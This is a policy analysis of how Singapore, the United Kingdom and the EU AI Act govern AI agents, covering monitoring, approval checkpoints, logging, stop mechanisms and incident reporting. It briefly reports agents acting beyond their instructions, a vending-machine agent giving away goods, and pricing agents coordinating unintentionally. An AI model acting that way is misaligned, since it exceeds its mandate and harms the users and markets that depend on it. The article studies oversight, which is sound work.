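On 14 October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, the government launched a starter kit for testing them. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit checks the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. An accreditation scheme for AI testing firms was introduced the same day, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation should help deployers that cannot judge the quality of a test, though it does not certify the agents being tested.

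Since tests cannot cover everything an agent may encounter, IMDA advises a gradual rollout, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or low-risk internal systems. GovTech, the government's technology agency, followed all three suggestions. It introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on systems outside critical infrastructure with lower levels of data access. The agents could not connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol.

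During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published version 1.5, extends access to the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. Tools are being added gradually, starting with Figma, a design program.

GovTech also relaxed one control to reduce the burden on approvers. It let users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where the agent can carry out some commands without asking for approval each time. Replacing approval with containment works well for code that has no effect outside the sandbox, but it would not work for payments, which must take effect outside it.

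The organisation should log what agents do after rollout and define in advance what triggers an alert, which might include an attempt at unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a short time. Statistical methods can detect unusual behaviour, and agents can monitor other agents. IMDA wants a planned response for each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has looked at the problem. In a catastrophic failure, the organisation should consider terminating the agent and switching to a fallback.

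Records of failures should be impossible to delete, but the framework sets no minimum period for keeping logs and no procedure for reporting incidents to the authorities.

Version 1.5 also recommends a review when the system changes. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, but replacing the model or giving the agent more autonomy may need a full review. Such a review would include the remote model swaps that China's device notice may not cover.

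### What users should know

The fourth part distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their work. Organisations should tell customers at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and decide, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees also need training in how agents commonly fail, and enough practice to do the work themselves when an agent is unavailable. Workday, a business software company, gives users of its recruitment and HR agents factsheets that also list what the agents cannot do, such as decide on a promotion.

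IMDA suggests that organisations may ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides. This is reasonable for an employee who has access to the underlying records. A customer can check a quoted price but not whether the agent sent her details to another company, so a general instruction to double-check gives her a responsibility she cannot fully carry out.

### Which law stands behind the framework?

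Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. That accountability comes from other law, so a customer could not sue a company simply for ignoring the framework. However, a court hearing a negligence claim might use the framework as evidence of what a careful organisation does.

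The Personal Data Protection Act is the clearest binding rule. It applies to private organisations that collect, use or disclose personal data, whether an employee or an AI agent handles the data. These organisations generally need consent or another legal ground, must take reasonable steps to secure the data, and must notify the regulator of serious breaches. Fines can reach S$1 million, or 10% of Singapore turnover for larger firms.

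Suppose a company gives an agent access to every customer record when it needs only a few, and the agent leaks them. The company may face a penalty for poor security. Following IMDA's advice on access would have reduced that risk. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the Act does not cover the mistake. The Act also does not cover public agencies, which follow separate government rules, or individuals acting in a personal or domestic capacity. The woman with the household agent would therefore have no duties under it, though the companies handling her data would.

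### Banks, insurers and payments

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The main expectations, as listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that institutions have clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and control the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk.

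Under guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a financial institution is accountable for the AI in its services even if another company developed or operates it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports.

The MAS guidelines set out "supervisory expectations" (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), although Digital Policy Alert makes them sound like law by describing "requirements" that "enter into force" in October 2027. Departing from a MAS guideline is not an offence and brings no civil penalty. But MAS can take it into account when assessing how risky an institution is, and a bank that needs its licence has a strong reason to comply.

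Institutions should meet sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful, so most of the agent-specific detail is still to come.

In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published a more technical proposal, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. It uses a checkpoint to verify and record each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out, to keep the action within a preset mandate and risk limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). MAS proposes this because, it says, agents increasingly act too fast for people to oversee in practice. These checkpoints therefore need not involve a person's approval, unlike IMDA's.

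Firms have tested the scheme in areas such as payments and wealth management. It ties control to individual actions more closely than anything else in Singapore's documents, but it has less official authority than the guidelines. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework under a MAS initiative.

Bank of Singapore, an OCBC subsidiary featured in IMDA's case studies, gives its agents much less freedom. They read tax filings, company reports and similar documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions on credit or on accepting a client. Staff check and approve the result.

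Consumers' own agents are harder for a bank to control, because an agent that logs in with its owner's password looks much like the owner. On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, advised people not to give agents their financial account logins because safeguards were insufficient to keep the agents within their instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026).

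*MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. It also reports Chia's remark that many institutions have not yet set terms or channels for agents to use their services. Until they do, the woman in the household example has the regulator's warning but may have no safer way to let her agent pay.

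### Is voluntary advice enough?

*Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, makes the usual case for a voluntary framework, connecting it to Singapore's policy of setting guardrails while leaving room for innovation. A voluntary framework can also be revised quickly. IMDA updated this one within four months to cover risks that arise between agents and to add advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent launched with limited security controls. IMDA tells organisations not to use OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. A legislature would have struggled to act on a single product that quickly.

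Voluntary advice can also be adapted to different settings. Dayos keeps its IT agent away from new software releases, while Tencent's CodeBuddy can deploy code under approval rules that vary by project. A single statutory list of forbidden actions probably wouldn't suit both companies.

A serious objection to the framework is that compliance is voluntary. A company that gives an agent broad permissions and keeps no useful logs has broken none of its rules. Companies that volunteer case studies are probably more careful than most, and their accounts describe controls much more than results. Letting a company decide how much risk to tolerate is reasonable when it would bear the loss itself, but harder to defend when the loss would fall on customers or outsiders who had no part in the decision.

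The government seems to recognise the problem. In October 2026 the ministry held that existing guidelines applied to agents while it reviewed the safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). On 4 November another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that the government was still working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

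If Singapore makes some of the advice binding, the easiest parts to enforce would be unique identities, protected logs and a working way to stop an agent, because an inspector can check whether they exist. Before requiring approval for "high-stakes" actions, Singapore would need to define that term much more tightly than IMDA's examples do.

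## How does the United Kingdom apply existing law to what agents do?

The United Kingdom has no statute on AI agents and no general AI act. Its regulators apply the law on consumers, personal data, financial services and online safety to whatever an agent does, and they hold the organisation behind the agent responsible. They can impose large fines when an agent's conduct breaks the laws they enforce. Singapore also relies on older laws, but IMDA wrote a detailed manual on running agents, while British regulators have published less practical detail.

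The four most important regulators are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO, now called the Information Commission), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. In a joint foresight paper published through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on 31 March 2026, they agree that existing regimes cover agents. They give the example of a single retail assistant, which could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and consumer law at once.

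Ministers want these regulators to encourage AI as well as regulate it. In the letter *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, ministers from the technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT) asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year, but the request creates no duty for companies.

### Responsible as for an employee

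The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, states the British position most plainly. A business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A shop therefore can't answer a customer's complaint by blaming its software vendor. The contract between the shop and the vendor will largely decide which of them bears the cost.

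The CMA's guidance gives four main pieces of advice to businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example by answering queries, processing refunds or running marketing campaigns.

A business should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. This is narrower than a duty to label every agent, because the underlying law bans misleading customers and does not mention agents. The business should also "train" the agent to comply with consumer law, for example to respect cancellation rights and to avoid misleading people by leaving out information. The CMA uses "train" loosely, to include choosing the agent's data, writing its prompts and testing it before deployment.

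The third piece of advice is to keep "a human in the loop", which in the CMA's examples means monitoring the agent after deployment rather than approving each step, as the phrase often implies. For an agent that handles refunds, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts. An agent could wrongly refuse a hundred refunds before the reviewer looked, which makes the last piece of advice, to correct problems quickly, more important. The CMA wants businesses to act especially fast when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

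Ignoring this advice does not by itself break the law. The binding rules are in statutes such as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which prohibits unfair commercial practices. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a business broke consumer law without going to court. It can fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also make it compensate customers.

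The CMA gives an example similar to the household agent, in which a comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The CMA says the service should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and whether it has links with suppliers. None of the CMA's examples covers an agent that also accepts the deal, so the guidance does not settle when such an agent should check back with the customer.

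Under an older law, the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, consumers generally have 14 days to cancel a service contract made online. The woman in that example could therefore leave the new broadband contract if she read the confirmation email in time, although she might have to pay for any service she had asked to start early. The seller would presumably treat such a request from her agent as hers.

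### Decisions about people

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could fully automate a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract or a law required it or the person explicitly consented. Since 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, have allowed most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

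A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must then tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These rights belong to the person the decision affects, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent, whereas the rights in point 6 of China's Opinions belong only to the user.

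The applicant uses these rights after the decision, so they do not require a person to approve it first. The DRCF summary slightly overstates the ICO's position when it describes ICO rules as requiring traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. The UK GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, which is hard without logs, but it has no general list of agent events that a company must record. For most significant decisions, an organisation can now leave people out of the process until somebody objects.

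Agents also make it harder to identify where a decision is made. A recruitment agent might collect references, score them, rank the candidates and offer interviews to the top five. A manager who approves only the invitations never sees the candidates the agent rejected, so it is doubtful that she is meaningfully involved in rejecting them.

When the household agent accepts a broadband contract, this has a legal effect on the woman. If the agent's provider controls how the agent uses her data, she could argue that the provider made a significant automated decision about her and must let her contest it. The provider would reply that she made the decision herself when she delegated the task. That argument is probably the better one for acts she could have expected, but weaker for a two-year contract she never considered. Parliament wrote these articles with lenders and employers in mind, and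 the point appears to be unsettled.

Other data protection duties apply throughout a run. An organisation must have a specific purpose for using personal data and use only what that purpose requires. In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, which is not formal guidance, the ICO warned that organisations may define purposes too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks. If the purpose is "help the user save money", almost any email might be relevant, so the limit excludes very little. To comply, a provider would have to divide the goal into narrower purposes, such as comparing energy tariffs, and limit the agent to the data each one requires.

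Under British law, a company can pass personal data to another company without consent if it has another legal ground, such as performing a contract, whereas China's law requires separate consent. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, which would probably include using an agent to read a household's whole inbox. Fines for the most serious breaches of the UK GDPR can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

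### When an agent becomes a financial service

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company must work out whether its agent does anything that requires authorisation, such as giving regulated financial advice, arranging financial products or providing payment services. The authorisation requirement is binding law and long predates the FCA's page. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime to carry on a regulated activity as a business without authorisation or an exemption.

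Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, not on how autonomous it is. A company may not need authorisation for an app that shows people their spending, but may need it if it later lets the app apply for loans. The FCA therefore expects companies to reassess whether they need authorisation as they add functions.

An open-ended agent could start carrying out a regulated activity without its provider adding any new function. If told to cut a household's costs, it might start with broadband, which is not a financial product, and then switch the home insurance, which may count as arranging insurance. The provider's safest course is to block regulated activities in the agent's tools or to seek authorisation for all those the agent could plausibly carry out.

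An authorised firm must also follow the Consumer Duty, the FCA's binding rules on how firms treat retail customers. It must act to deliver good outcomes for them, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm, giving them information they can use and supporting their financial objectives. It must monitor those outcomes and fix problems. Business Quarter reports that for agents this includes establishing how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have delegated. The firm and its senior managers remain accountable when a supplier provides the technology.

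The Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor what happens to customers, so a firm could comply by tracking complaints, losses and refunds without recording each tool call. The duty binds only firms within the FCA's remit, which excludes the maker of a general-purpose assistant that does nothing requiring authorisation.

In separate advice to consumers, the FCA describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. Payment law is somewhat firmer. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and her bank must generally refund unauthorised payments. Banks must authenticate the payer for many online payments, often with a code or a fingerprint. This can work as an approval checkpoint, unless the bank sends the code to an inbox that the agent can read. If the woman gave her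 agent a card and a vague instruction, she and the bank may well disagree about whether she consented to the fee.

### How much autonomy do financial firms allow?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October, gives an idea of how many agents these rules affect. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which asked about agents in detail and let firms report more than one kind of use. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

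| How the agents work | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| They support a person's decision | 80% |
| They carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| They need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| They start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. Firms had deployed office productivity and coding agents more widely than any other type. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

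These figures suggest that financial firms are avoiding the hardest legal questions by keeping agents away from the acts that raise them. The firms surveyed may not be typical, though. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes that the survey was voluntary, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part. It also covers only agents that financial firms deploy, so it would not include a customer's own agent logging in to her bank.

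DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Some of the others may monitor customer outcomes by other means, and a tool that drafts internal memos needs less monitoring than one that pays claims. Still, a firm that gives agents more autonomy without monitoring or reviewing them will struggle to show that it meets the Consumer Duty.

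Relying on outside suppliers makes monitoring harder. Outside companies provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. In addition, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them. The FCA still holds the firm accountable for these systems.

### When online safety law applies

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services on which users can encounter one another's content. It has no category for agents, but an agent product falls within the Act if it has one of these functions.

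Under the Online Safety Act 2023, an agent that searches several websites or databases can count as a search service, and a product that lets people share their agents' output with other users can count as a user-to-user service. If someone sends an agent to post on a social network, the Act treats the posts as that user's content, and the network has the same duties as if the user had typed them. As passed, the Act did not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user and does no searching. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to such chatbots.

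The household agent could well count as a search service, since it looks across the web for cheaper deals. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that it shows people illegal content, and protect children who are likely to use it. These duties do not cover whether the agent signed a sensible contract. In the foresight paper, Ofcom promises only to take account of the risks from agents where they fall within its regimes. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

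### The regulators' joint position

In their foresight paper, the four regulators call for clear thresholds for human approval. This is the closest they come to a common rule on approval, but it is not policy. They leave open who should define the thresholds and whether these should depend on money, reversibility or something else. IMDA, by contrast, gives examples of each kind of threshold. According to the law firm Ashurst, the paper also describes five levels of agent, from "tool" to "autonomous actor", but these levels do not change anyone's duties.

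Approval thresholds would at least interrupt an agent that compares offers, agrees a contract and pays in a single process. The regulators also warn that agents setting prices may learn to coordinate even if nobody intended it. An approval threshold would not catch this, because each price could look reasonable to the person approving it. Someone would have to monitor prices across the market. The regulators are already experimenting with agents that check compliance.

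By the autumn, the regulators had turned to personal agents, which companies sell directly to the public. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the regulators' joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to these products and how the regulators will work together as use grows. The statement creates no new duties, but it makes it harder for a provider to claim that it thought the law did not apply.

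On 16 November they followed it with a joint letter to the Chancellor and the ministers responsible for digital policy, business and AI. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on the regulators' work that also sets out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market. In the letter, the regulators complain that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*), but acknowledge that some firms did engage early and constructively.

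The DRCF (2026) had launched its Thematic Innovation Hub in October 2025, with agents as the first theme, so that regulators could engage earlier with companies developing them. But no general British law requires a company to consult these regulators before it launches a personal agent. A company that doesn't consult them may harm its relationship with four regulators but breaks no rule, which is probably why the regulators took the complaint to ministers.

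Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, thinks ministers have been too slow themselves. He knows of no published government position on personal agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. The joint documents mainly concern consumers, and he argues that rules for shopping agents should not become the default for public services, where mistakes can have profound consequences. His argument is reasonable, because a wrong benefits claim is harder to correct than a cancelled subscription.

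### Are the regulators looking for gaps?

The FCA says on its AI page that it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and will rely on existing frameworks. But PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported in July that the regulator was calling for tougher AI rules. The difference may come partly from the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance. The FCA expects AI to initiate transactions and execute decisions "within agreed parameters".

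According to *FCA's Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm Freeths, the review has raised the question of whether some AI services are beginning to resemble regulated advice, guidance or distribution. If the FCA's remit expanded to include them, more providers of agents would need authorisation and would have to follow the Consumer Duty. That would be a large change for a general-purpose assistant, even without any new rules about AI. The question remains open, and the FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with technology companies, financial firms and policymakers to work on how agents fit into the market.

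Others are less sure that existing frameworks are adequate. Burges Salmon quotes a speech on shopping and trading agents in which the speaker concedes that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The speaker expects the biggest problems to include how users can securely consent to many transactions at once and who pays when an agent's transaction is wrong or fraudulent. Comparing an agent to an employee helps when a business's agent harms a customer, but it helps less when the customer's own agent makes the mistake, because the customer is not a business and may not have the control over the agent that an employer has over an employee.

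### Before launch or after the harm

A few British duties apply before an agent acts. The provider must obtain FCA authorisation if the agent will carry out regulated activities, and must complete an impact assessment if the agent's use of personal data is likely to be high-risk. A company already covered by the Online Safety Act must reassess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service, and adding an agent may well count as one. Only the first of these duties requires a regulator's permission. Companies carry out the two assessments themselves, and a regulator may never read them.

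While the agent runs, the provider or deployer must keep the agent's use of personal data secure and within its purpose, and an authorised financial firm must monitor customer outcomes. Consumer law, by contrast, does not require a business to get permission before using an agent to deal with customers. The CMA's advice on testing and review helps a business avoid a breach, but the fine depends on how the business treats its customers. The rights to cancel a contract, reclaim an unauthorised payment or contest an automated decision also apply only after the contract, payment or decision has been made, and a person must first notice it.

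No British regulator appears to have announced a penalty over an AI agent's conduct by early December 2026. The nearest case is Ofcom's investigation of X, opened in January 2026 after people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others without their consent. That case concerns content a model generated on request, not an agent that signed, paid or deleted something on its own. Until a regulator or court decides a case about an agent's own actions, companies cannot know how far the employee comparison goes, for example whether careful testing and review of an agent would reduce a fine.

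## How far does the EU AI Act follow an agent after it is on the market?

The EU AI Act is binding law, and for some agents it covers far more of their operation than the Chinese, Singaporean or British rules now in force. From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider of a high-risk agent must build in logs and a way to stop it, track its performance after sale and report serious incidents. Many agents will never fall under these duties. For now, the European Commission mostly enforces separate duties on the companies that make the underlying models.

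### Two layers of duties

One layer of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

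A voluntary code of practice helps these providers show that they comply. It lists four risks that each provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), providers that follow the code also test a model with tools attached, for example as part of an agent pursuing a goal over many steps.

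The other layer covers AI systems, including finished agents, and most of its duties apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and justice. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. The exemption might therefore cover an agent that only books interview rooms but would not cover one that ranks applicants.

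| Agent | Model duties | High-risk system duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent built on a general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |
| Household agent limited to bills and shopping, built on the same model | Yes | No |
| Credit-scoring agent built on a small model trained only for that | No | Yes |
| Stock-checking agent built on a small single-purpose model | No | No |

The last two cases are probably rare, since the European Commission notes that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply even to an agent in the last row. Since 2 August 2026, providers must also design agents that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. For example, a salesperson who haggles with the household agent by chat is entitled to know that it is AI.

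### When a general assistant becomes high-risk

An open-ended agent is hard to classify because high-risk status depends on the purpose its provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

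According to the law firm Arthur Cox, keeping a person involved does not change the classification either. A recruitment agent is high-risk whether it rejects applicants alone or waits for a manager. The Act therefore classifies systems by purpose rather than by autonomy. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider can still keep its assistant out of the high-risk class by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. An employer might nevertheless tell the assistant to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Read literally, this rule could make an employer that gives one such instruction responsible for testing and documenting a product it did not build.

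The original provider must help the employer comply. Lawmakers spelled out in 2026 that this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The same exclusion therefore keeps the provider out of the high-risk class and leaves the employer without help. That seems a poor result, since the employer knows much less about the product.

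### Dates, standards and guidance

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles and law-firm notes written before July often give the old dates.

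Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be subject to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers some reason to launch early, although few agents are likely to stay unchanged for long.

Lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. Nannini and colleagues reported that, of the main standards due by the end of 2026, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry by April. Separate drafts cover risk management, cybersecurity, and logging and human oversight. The risk management draft will require providers to consider a system's autonomy when they identify its risks. Following a standard gives a provider the presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

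The Commission has published little about agents specifically. It describes its thinking on them as "only preliminary" and says it will consider strategies for addressing their risks if necessary. It has also invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. A provider planning for 2027 therefore has to work mainly from the Act.

### What the high-risk rules require after release

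| Provision | Who must act | What they must do, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | System provider | Build in automatic event logs before sale; the system must be able to record throughout its life |
| Article 14, human oversight | System provider, with measures for the deployer | Before sale, design the system so that people can oversee and stop it during use |
| Article 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor, and suspend use if a serious risk appears |
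| Article 72, monitoring | System provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life |
| Article 73, incidents | System provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases |
| Articles 3(23) and 43(4), substantial modification | Whoever makes the change | Obtain a new conformity assessment for the changed system |

Article 12 requires logs only of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It does not list tool calls, prompts or intermediate plans. The provider of a recruitment agent would struggle to serve those purposes without recording which applications the agent opened and how it ranked them, but the Act leaves that judgement to the provider. Providers and deployers must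 each keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require a person to approve each action. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act explicitly requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other high-risk agents, the provider must decide whether effective oversight needs prior approval, and a market surveillance authority may disagree with that decision.

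Much of the daily work falls on the deployer. An employer using the recruitment agent must give its overseers training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think the agent poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the relevant authority and suspend use. This is probably the closest the Act comes to a duty to intervene in a running agent.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, confirm that these duties do not apply to people using AI privately. So if the household agent were high-risk, its provider would have duties but the woman would not, and nobody would have to monitor it as a deployer.

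Article 72 requires the provider to keep checking that its system complies, using data from deployers and other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could expose a problem between a recruitment agent and applicants' agents. However, the provider has to obtain the data, and an employer may not want to share its hiring records with a software firm.

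Article 73 shortens the reporting deadline to 10 days for a death and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the recruitment agent systematically rejected women, the provider would have to report it. The provider might also have to report the agent for emailing a candidate's salary history to the wrong manager, since data protection is a fundamental right, but not for booking fifty useless interviews. Before reporting, the provider must establish that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, which may take a while when several companies' agents were involved.

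### Is a drifting agent still the same product?

An agent's behavior can change without anyone releasing a new version if it accumulates memories, gains access to a tool, or runs on a model that another company updates. The Act's definition of a substantial modification determines whether such a change requires a new assessment.

A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements before sale. A change made after release counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

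Nannini and colleagues argue that agents make it hard to distinguish adaptation that a provider anticipated from a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If a provider cannot tell how its agent's behaviour has changed, it cannot show that the running version is still as safe as the one assessed.

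The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which, according to the paper, includes accumulated memory. This makes it hard to argue that an agent with a fuller memory has not changed because the same software is responding to new input. A provider that leaves memory out of its assessment omits a factor that may decide who gets an interview.

A more convincing reply is that the argument holds only for untraceable drift. The recruitment agent's provider could document in advance what the agent may remember and prohibit memory from changing the selection criteria. It could then run the same invented applications every week and investigate when the rankings change. This would not explain every change, but it would show when the agent left the range the provider had assessed. A provider would struggle to write representative tests for an open-ended agent, so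 the paper's conclusion is much stronger there.

China's notice on devices may not cover updates to a remote model, but under the EU definition, the test is whether an update affects compliance, wherever the model runs. The system provider may still have trouble judging this. Model providers must keep their documentation current and give firms that build on their models a "good understanding" of capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A notice that the new version "performs better on complex tasks" would do little to help the system provider judge compliance.

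### Five criticisms

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act handles performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They argue that lawmakers assumed AI systems had clear limits and fairly stable risks when released, and that agents often have neither.

Their criticism on performance focuses on Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and consistent. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, but there may be no single correct decision when an agent allocating scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Robustness fits agents better, but the Act's examples of how to achieve it are backup systems and fail-safe plans. These would not have helped much with the agent that lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*.

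The text gives providers more room than this suggests. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a provider can measure things that do have right answers, such as how often the agent exceeded its budget or skipped a required check. Article 9 also requires continuous risk management that uses data from monitoring after release. The paper objects that Article 9 covers only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce. But a spending limit is a design measure that caps the loss even from tricks no designer foresaw. The vending machine illustrates a different weakness. Neither article would have applied to it, because running a shop is not an Annex III use.

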